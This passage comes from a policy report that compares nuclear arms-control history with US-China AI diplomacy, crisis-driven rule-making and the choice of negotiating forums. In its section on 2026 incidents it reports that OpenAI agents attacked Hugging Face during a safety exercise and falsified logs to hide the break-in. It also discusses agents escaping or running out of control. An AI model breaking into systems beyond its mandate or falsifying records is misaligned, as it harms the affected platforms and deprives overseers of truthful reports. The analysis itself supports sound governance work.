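American negotiators could try out any inspection scheme on an American company first. If OpenAI would refuse to admit Chinese inspectors on the proposed terms, Beijing is unlikely to make DeepSeek admit American ones. Washington should also avoid repeating the mistake it made with Iraq, when it read too much into a refusal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China's focus on practical applications conceals a programme "hidden in the mountains". China might refuse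 inspections to hide such a programme, but it could equally be afraid of spies.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a group led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspection alone could never make national atomic programmes safe, because peaceful and military work used the same materials and many of the same plants. The group proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any dangerous plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

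President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The talks went as follows:

1. On 14 June, Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones, but only after the control system was working.
2. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would remain.
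3. On 1 July, with the talks still going on, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.
4. On 30 December, the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, it went no further.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and give up their own programme while the Americans still had bombs and no fixed date for giving them up. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they knew whether Moscow would admit inspectors. The veto posed the same kind of problem. The Soviets could use it to block any punishment for cheating, but if they gave it up, they could expect the United States and its friends to outvote them.

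According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. According to another, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring in Washington also contributed to the plan's failure.

Better terms might not have persuaded Stalin. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies were already sending him American designs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Perhaps the Americans could have handed over some of their bomb material at the same time as the Soviets opened their first mines to inspectors. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted, but an AI agreement in which both sides gave something up at each stage would at least not require either to go first.

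### Eight years to a partial test ban

Fallout from nuclear tests prompted the campaign to stop them. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, far more than its designers expected, and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years, scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and thousands of scientists signed a petition for a ban.

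In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a nuclear test ban as part of a larger agreement on conventional and nuclear disarmament, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The test ban made progress only after the two sides separated it from the other disarmament proposals. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that President Eisenhower came to favour a ban after scientists persuaded his administration that violations could be detected.

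Talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, and both sides stopped testing while they negotiated. They soon disagreed about underground tests. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the air, but they couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow wanted to agree on the treaty first and work out verification afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The two sides had had much the same disagreement in 1946.

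The Soviets had a reason to be suspicious. In May 1960 they shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended any hope of a treaty under Eisenhower. That August, according to a chronology in TIME, they offered three inspections when the Americans had suggested 20. They withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By then they had resumed testing and rejected a proposal by President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, for a ban on atmospheric tests that would not have required inspections.

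The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Communication between them was poor, and one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two countries signed an agreement to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This "hotline" used teleprinters because written messages were less likely to cause misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters. The agreement was easy to reach because it limited no weapons and required no inspections.

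The dispute over inspections continued even after the crisis. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, believing that an American negotiator had said this would be enough. Kennedy's officials denied that he had, and asked for eight to ten, then seven. Khrushchev had already persuaded his government to accept inspections, and he felt the Americans had made him look foolish.

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev allowed Soviet newspapers to print. Kennedy announced that talks would resume in Moscow and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev then signalled that he would accept a partial ban.

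The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, met Khrushchev on 15 July. In a telegram that day, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections altogether. Harriman and his British colleague saw no point in arguing. They said for the record that they preferred a complete ban but would accept one in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but he settled for a promise to discuss it later.

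Negotiators finished the treaty on 25 July, ten days after that meeting. They moved quickly because years of discussion had already narrowed their disagreements, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised his generals that he would continue underground tests.

### What dropping underground tests gained and lost

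Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, neither side needed inspectors. The superpowers stopped testing in the open air and radioactive fallout fell sharply, which was what most of the protesters wanted. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but their tests caused much less fallout than the superpowers' had.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground, and built many thousands more warheads. Public concern faded as the fallout declined. The treaty was meant to be a "first step" towards a complete ban, but a treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996, and the US Senate then rejected it.

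The two sides probably could not have compromised between seven inspections and three, because many senators thought that even seven would be too few, and the Soviets had grown less willing to allow any. A partial ban was probably the best treaty that both countries would have ratified that year. Kennedy might have strengthened it by asking for a limit on the size of underground tests, since distant instruments could detect large ones. The superpowers agreed to such a limit in 1974.

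An AI agreement could make a similar trade. Governments might ban the release of models that fail certain tests, and outsiders could check compliance by using the released models. Companies could still train more capable models and use them privately, much as the superpowers went on testing underground. This would protect the public from some misuse, but not from models that escape during testing. If voters stopped worrying about AI because the products they used seemed safe, limiting what happens inside the laboratories could become harder.

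### American and Chinese talks, from Woodside to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called them constructive, but said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned to export controls. The two sides did not announce another round.

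In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the official American summary. As written, this would allow an AI model to warn of an attack or suggest targets, provided a person made the final decision, though some accounts make it sound like a ban on any AI in nuclear command. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he thought its officials weren't particularly interested.

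The United States and China became interested in talks on AI in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Before the summit, American officials had spoken only of a communication channel whose form was still undecided.

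By July, the US and Chinese governments were planning talks before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced both the channel and the dialogue but left unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

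In public, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they had only agreed in principle to explore one.

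Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Almost everything publicly known about their understanding on military AI comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, and his wording was ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions". An AI system that fired at a single drone without human involvement would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

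None of the written statements released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In Xinhua's account, Xi says that the two countries should keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military operations. Xinhua still calls the technology AI, although the White House said in September that both leaders would call it super intelligence.

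Trump said he and Xi thought some minimal safeguards would be good, but when reporters asked what these might be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, said all three broadly agreed that security threats from AI need attention.

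The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials expect them to discuss tariffs, and neither government has said that the meeting will produce anything new on AI.

### Small steps or a broad bargain

The incident channel resembles the hotline, and several experts want to make it work before the two governments try anything harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it. One likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

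Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they would focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This trigger would probably be easier to agree on than Triolo's, but it would leave out agents that broke in without doing damage.

The small steps on offer to Beijing are mostly ones that Washington wants. Sullivan said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. A broader bargain could give them something in return, such as chips or an equal limit on American companies. Some Americans fear a trap too. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington needs realistic expectations based on its own interests. The newspaper describes a pattern in which China wins concessions by saying that it is behind, as Washington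 now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

The test ban suggests that negotiators should be able to drop parts of a bargain without losing the rest. If the Soviets had insisted on general disarmament or a non-aggression pact, they would have had no treaty in 1963. But negotiators who take only the easiest parts may end up with nothing left to offer for the hard ones. The United States could agree to exchange testing methods with China now, for example, and offer a larger supply of chips only if China accepts inspections.

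### Unofficial talks between experts

Experts without official positions can discuss ideas that governments aren't ready to propose. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In 2023, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

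The participants' statement was not binding, and it is hard to tell how much it influenced officials. Chinese participants often need permission to attend, so they may repeat their government's position. Americans might speak only for themselves and have little influence on the president. The Pugwash scientists had some of the same problems during the Cold War, but they kept meeting until a few of their ideas became useful.

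The most useful work now may be routine preparation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake could start or prolong a war. He also thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions have to stay with humans. American and Chinese experts could write such scenarios together and work out when each government would use the incident channel. They could also try to fool each other's inspection devices on an ordinary chip cluster that holds no secrets.

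### Whether to link AI safety to chips

The American and Chinese trade teams now coordinate most of the AI talks, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The commentary predicts that the talks will turn towards export controls as a result. This arrangement is practical because the trade teams meet often and know each other, but it makes AI safety harder to keep separate from chips and tariffs.

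There is a good case for linking chip exports to an agreement limiting AI training. Advanced chips are among the few things that the United States controls and China has wanted, so they could serve as a side payment. Enforcing the limit would also require counting them. The United States could license one shipment after China opens one large data centre to inspection, and the two could then repeat the exchange. If either side stopped, the other would have lost only one shipment or one inspection.

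The offer may be worth less than it seems. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, as it tries to develop its own, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. More chips would also help Chinese companies catch up, which is what many American supporters of export controls most want to prevent. If a president sold them in exchange for a promise that proved worthless, the race would be closer and perhaps more dangerous.

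Linkage also lets a trade dispute interrupt work on safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The leaders still discussed AI, but under strict linkage either could have refused to. In Geneva in 2024, a complaint about export controls was enough to dominate the conversation.

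The incident channel should probably stay separate from disputes over chips, while chip supply should probably be part of any talks on a training limit. Both countries benefit from hearing about a runaway agent quickly, even during a trade war. A training limit would require both to give up much more, and China seems to have little reason to accept one while the United States could keep cutting its supply of chips.

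### Whether the talks are a beginning or a limit

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. The United States is ahead, he argues, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither wants to slow down. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly said in May that formal talks with China on governing AI lacked support in Washington because many American policymakers believed that the winner of the race would take everything.

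Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups from the September summit could keep disputes from escalating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

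These views are closer than they look, since McGuire also thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. The two governments have already gone further than Mehta's description of Washington in May suggested. But they have mostly agreed to talk, and the belief that there is a race one country can win persists. The test ban could support either side, since it followed the hotline within weeks but took 33 years to lead to a complete ban.

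Supporters of a stronger agreement could learn more from the channel than from another summit. If officials name the people who will run it, agree on what they must report and test it with an invented incident, later agreements can use it. If Trump and Xi let the trade truce lapse when it expires on 10 January 2027 and their officials still answer each other's messages about AI, the channel will have survived the kind of dispute that derailed the Geneva talks.

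## Preparing for a crisis that opens the way

Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban. Many people who want an AI agreement expect governments to act only after a similar scare. But many disasters change very little, and those that do bring change mostly help people who already have a proposal ready.

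### How a disaster changes politics, and why the effect fades

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as separate streams of problems, proposals and politics. Problems compete for attention, specialists work on proposals that may be unrelated to the current problem, and elections and public moods change for other reasons. When a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, a "window" opens and a new policy becomes possible. A sudden, visible harm, known as a focusing event, can open the window by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda.

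In March 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil. Congress had argued for years about oil spills without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one in August 1990, after the public saw pictures of oil-covered birds. Much of the law had already been proposed before the spill, which mainly made the proposal harder to keep blocking.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined focusing events more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his definition: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. A single event often fails to open a policy window,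 and governments are more likely to act once they have experienced the same problem several times.

The window closes partly because a newly alarmed public loses interest as it realises what a solution would take, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, points out that opponents therefore gain by slowing everything down until the alarm has passed. They can also offer a rival explanation of what went wrong. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause.

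### Chatham House's four conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues looked at three crises to find out when a crisis leads to useful rules. They name four conditions:

- Framing. Leaders describe the event as a danger to many countries, and not as one company's or one government's mistake.
- Legitimate authority. Somebody can decide quickly, and the others accept that person's or body's right to do so.
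- Existing channels. Officials already have laws, forums or emergency procedures they can use. A crisis speeds these up but rarely creates them.
- Aligned incentives. Enough governments and companies still gain from the new rules after the fear has gone.

Three crises are too few to prove that all four conditions are necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues give a slightly different list elsewhere in the paper, which includes harm that falls equally on all the major powers. Chernobyl fits that condition poorly, because the fallout landed mostly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe, yet the United States signed the agreements that followed. The conditions are most useful for working out what is missing before a crisis.

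### What earlier crises produced

The table compares six crises, including some that led to no new treaty.

| Crisis | First international result | Time taken | What governments left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Advisory guidelines on nuclear accidents | About five years | Any binding duty to warn other countries |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two binding conventions | Five months | Reactor safety, until 1994 |
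| Financial crisis, September 2008 | A summit of G20 leaders, then a new board for financial regulators | Two months, then under seven | Any treaty |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | An action plan on nuclear safety | Six months | Binding new safety rules |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | No new agreement | – | Any international way to respond |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | The Pandemic Agreement | Over five years | Its annex on sharing pathogen samples and vaccines |

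The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for two agreements on 21 May and told the drafters to take account of the agency's existing guidelines. Governments adopted both agreements on 26 September. One obliges states to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other obliges states to cooperate in providing help. The notification convention entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

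Negotiators could work this fast because much of the preparation had been done before Chernobyl. The IAEA had sent its members model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but very little radiation escaped. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that the accident revived interest in a treaty. Officials thought that negotiating one would take too long, so they decided to write advisory guidelines first and perhaps turn them into a treaty later. The IAEA published the guidelines in 1984 and 1985, and they provided much of the groundwork for the treaties that followed Chernobyl.

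Neither convention made any reactor safer. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, also argues that the notification convention should cover lesser incidents as well as accidents. Governments did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties. Agreement on safety was probably slower and weaker because safety standards can cost billions and affect how a country runs its own power stations, while warning the neighbours costs little.

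The same difficulty arose after three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the safety convention that would have set stricter aims for new reactors and extended them to existing ones where possible. In February 2015 governments failed to agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. They had more success with a convention on compensation for nuclear damage that states had adopted in 1997. The IAEA notes that it entered into force in 2015, when Japan joined.

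During the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders met in Washington two months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. The following April they created the Financial Stability Board out of a weaker forum. Wilkinson and colleagues say leaders acted quickly because all the major economies were losing banks and credit at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The new rules on how much capital banks must hold took years longer. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules.

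The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A lone researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Wilkinson and colleagues count the aftermath as a success for Britain, which centralised its response to cyberattacks, but accept that the attack led to little international action. They also suggest that it clarified what states may not attack. That seems to overstate its effect, because UN experts had already agreed on a norm against attacking critical infrastructure in 2015, and the next group disbanded without a report a month after WannaCry.

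COVID-19 did far more damage, killing over 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it built up over weeks, experts had expected a pandemic, and it had no single location. Governments had time to blame each other and compete for vaccines. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish the annex, which they had meant to do by May 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international machinery. This is slightly too harsh, because governments also amended the existing International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. As after Fukushima, governments made more progress by working with an existing agreement than by negotiating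 a new one.

Most fast results either placed little burden on the governments concerned or built on something they already had. A duty to report AI incidents could meet both conditions, but a limit on training does not yet meet either. A crisis alone would probably not make up for that.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed governments in spring 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health services. In July, OpenAI's agents did real damage when they attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA reports that they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

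Several government actions followed, but some of them had begun earlier.

| Action | Timing | What was already under way | Likely effect of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China discuss an emergency channel, May | Weeks after Mythos | Talks in 2023 and 2024, which had lapsed | Mythos revived the idea |
| Trump asks companies for early access to models, 2 June | Within about two months of Mythos | Biden had required reports on large models, a rule Trump revoked | Mythos was probably the main cause |
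| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on loss of control, 21 September | Ten weeks after Hugging Face | The panel, but not the brief | The attack caused it |
| The Security Council discusses frontier AI, 23 September | Ten weeks after Hugging Face | France was due to chair the Council that month | The attack probably helped |
| Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel, late September | Ten weeks after Hugging Face | Discussions since May | The attack may have added urgency |
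| The White House accord with AI companies, 29 September | Eleven weeks after Hugging Face | The June order | The attack probably influenced the terms |

The evidence is strongest for a link between Mythos and the US–China talks, because officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted the talks. Jake Sullivan, who had doubted the incoming Trump team's interest in AI talks, said in May that its attitude had changed within weeks. But the Beijing summit was already planned, and American officials had tried the same idea before, so Mythos gave a second administration a reason to return to it.

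Chesterman also points to cybersecurity concerns in explaining the June order, and mentions Mythos. The order shows that alarm can lead a government that dislikes regulation to act, but the order is limited. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government keeps its method of testing models classified.

Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel soon after the Hugging Face attack, but they might well have done so even if OpenAI's safety exercise had gone normally. Their officials had been discussing a channel for two months when the attack happened, and the two presidents would still have met in September. The attack did give officials a concrete case to plan for, and the trigger that Paul Triolo suggested for the channel closely resembles the attack.

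The attack also had indirect effects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited it in an essay calling for companies to slow down, and Norway's prime minister cited the warnings of company heads when he began contacting other leaders. It is impossible to say how much the attack, Amodei's essay, and work that Norway would have done anyway each contributed to the leaders' call that followed.

By late November, more than four months after the attack, governments had adopted no binding agreement on frontier AI. The four conditions help explain why this was slower than after Chernobyl:

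- Framing. Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, and some researchers blamed OpenAI's poor security more than its models.
- Legitimate authority. The United States had voted against the UN panel that investigated the attack.
- Existing channels. No international body had a mandate to negotiate on frontier AI, and nobody had anything like the IAEA's guidelines for drafters to start from.
- Aligned incentives. An American company's agents had attacked an American platform, so Washington could deal with it alone. Mythos seemed to threaten computers in both countries, which may be why it did more for talks with China.

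The attack also killed nobody. A more harmful one would get more attention, but the same pieces would still be missing. Governments tend to respond to repeated experience, so the incidents of 2026 may still influence them later if people keep a good record of what happened.

### What to have ready

The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) are a good model. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in writing them during one of the tenser periods of the Cold War. Together with the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues, they suggest this checklist for AI:

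1. Draft texts. Supporters should settle the main duties and the wording now, and write the text in parts that negotiators can use separately. After an AI agent escapes, they might need the parts on reporting and testing but not the part on biological weapons. Each draft should come with a list of who would have to approve it in each country, because a text that needs 67 senators is not ready if nobody has spoken to any of them.
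2. Named contacts. The nuclear guidelines ask each state for people whom others can reach at any hour, and for substitutes. They also recommend testing the lines often, verifying that a message is genuine and agreeing on a language beforehand. For AI, the list should include engineers at the companies, since an official at a foreign ministry can't shut down an agent.
3. Agreed triggers. Under the guidelines, if a nuclear plant's own emergency plan required it to alert outside authorities and the danger zone crossed a border, the government was to tell its neighbour at once. An AI agreement could similarly require a message whenever a company tells its own government that one of its agents has broken into computers abroad. Officials would not have to debate in the middle of the night whether the incident was serious enough. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident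 affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.
4. Trusted evaluators. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency duties, secure funding and teams that can work across borders. The institutes would also need reliable records from the companies, stored where an agent can't alter them. If testers from rival countries had worked together before, they would have a better chance of agreeing on what happened.
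5. A communications plan. The guidelines ask neighbouring governments to inform the public simultaneously, as far as possible, and to give consistent advice. An AI plan should settle who speaks first and how they will describe what they don't yet know. Supporters of a treaty should also be able to explain in a few sentences how it would have prevented or limited this particular incident. If it wouldn't have, they should say so, because opponents will.

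Governments can practise most of this with a fictional incident. Companies need to prepare too, for example by building reliable ways to pause a model, which Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend.

Guidelines written in advance won't make a frightened government honest. Soviet experts took part in the meetings that produced the 1985 guidelines, yet Soviet leaders still kept quiet about Chernobyl. The guidelines only advised neighbouring states that might want to make arrangements with each other. They helped negotiators in the summer of 1986 much more than they had helped people exposed to the fallout that April.

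Drafts can also be useful without a sudden catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American officials had a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready years before other governments supported the idea, and the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

### The risks of relying on a crisis

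An AI catastrophe may be impossible to recover from. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, a treaty drafted in advance would be useless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five serious AI accidents would be unrecoverable. A government that refuses to limit training until the first serious accident accepts a 20% chance of never being able to limit it.

The incidents that governments can learn from may be too small to make them act. The Hugging Face attack was recoverable, and it led to no limits on AI. An accident large enough to persuade a president might be irreversible. Preparing for a crisis therefore makes most sense for misuse and limited accidents, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. It is a poor plan for the worst kind of loss of control, which governments would have to prevent.

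While governments wait for a crisis, AI chips spread to more places and a limit on AI becomes harder to verify. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He also cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action on a different kind of problem. His list of institutions is persuasive, but it includes only institutions that exist, so it can't show how often crises fail to produce one.

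Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree in advance. A minister who hears only the case for acting after a crisis could put everything off until then, but most of the checklist can be done without one. This year, a government could require its companies to report serious incidents, and it would benefit even if it never signed a treaty. Supporters should also avoid seeming to hope for a crisis, or exaggerating a small incident to create one, because either would lose them the trust of the officials they need.

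Rules made in haste can be bad or open to abuse. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act. The National Security Agency later relied on one of its sections to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. Badly written rules can also apply to harmless people. Chesterman mentions a 1984 American computer-crime law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

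Emergency powers over AI could be worse, because a president who could shut down any model might use that power against a company that had criticised him. Wilkinson and colleagues want such powers to depend on triggers written in advance, with limits set by courts and strict transparency rules. An expiry date would also help, but probably not much on its own. The section of the Patriot Act used to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire in 2005, and Congress kept renewing it for years.

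Writing the rules before a crisis makes hasty mistakes less likely, because critics have time to find the flaws. Civil liberties groups and the governments of poorer countries should see the drafts now, because few legislators will listen to them in the week after an attack.

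## Choosing the forum and the legal form

After Chernobyl, governments could start negotiating within weeks because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already there to bring them together. No organization has a comparable mandate for frontier AI. Supporters of an agreement therefore have to choose where governments should negotiate and what legal form the agreement should take, and both choices affect who can block it.

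### What each kind of forum offers

A forum has legitimacy if governments accept its decisions even when they lose the argument. Legitimacy matters most for rules that many countries must follow. Forums also differ in speed, technical expertise and who controls the agenda.

| Forum | Legitimacy | Speed | Expertise on frontier AI | Who controls the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | High, since every state has a seat | Weeks for a resolution, years for a treaty | Little of their own | Any member can propose a text |
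| Summit series | Depends on the guest list | About one declaration a year | Borrowed from companies and safety institutes | The host |
| Regional organisations | High among members | Years, but the result can be law | Mostly legal | Members and permanent staff |
| Small groups | Low outside the group | Months | The best available | Members |
| Bilateral talks | Low with third countries | Weeks, if both leaders want a deal | Whatever the two governments have | The two leaders |

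In 2024, UN advisers found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had no part in seven prominent AI initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). A government that was left out has little reason to help later, for example by refusing to host a forbidden training run. But technical work goes better in small groups. Since 2024, AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have tested models together, which would be very hard with 193 delegations.

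Of the two leading powers, Washington also prefers to work in small groups of friendly countries, while Beijing prefers the UN. An agreement could use several forums. The two powers could settle a training limit, the institutes could write the tests, and a UN meeting could invite all other countries to join. But a government that doesn't want to act in one forum can always say the matter belongs in another.

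### What the summits, the treaty and the new bodies have produced

A summit's host has a lot of influence over what the summit achieves. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023, limited its agenda to the most capable AI models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not commit to any limits on AI, but several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and the governments commissioned the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

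At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the threshold at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. About a dozen companies had published such a policy by the end of 2025. Each chose its own threshold, and nobody can penalise a company that changes it.

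The later summits attracted more governments but placed lighter demands on AI companies. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement in February 2025, though Britain and the United States refused. The Delhi declaration a year later won American support, but it is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Delhi included poorer countries that Bletchley had left out. Still, Seoul achieved the most if an agreement is judged by what a company immediately has to do differently. The summits have no permanent staff to check whether anyone has kept the previous year's promises.

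The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it the day it opened. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, and it didn't have them by the end of 2025.

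Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about catastrophic risk. It would require governments to assess the risks AI poses to human rights and to consider whether to ban some uses. But it excludes national defence, lets states exempt their security services, and mostly doesn't apply to models still in development, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Mills describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building AI capacity in poorer countries. Many of those countries would welcome the help, but nothing in that description would limit a frontier company, Chinese or American.

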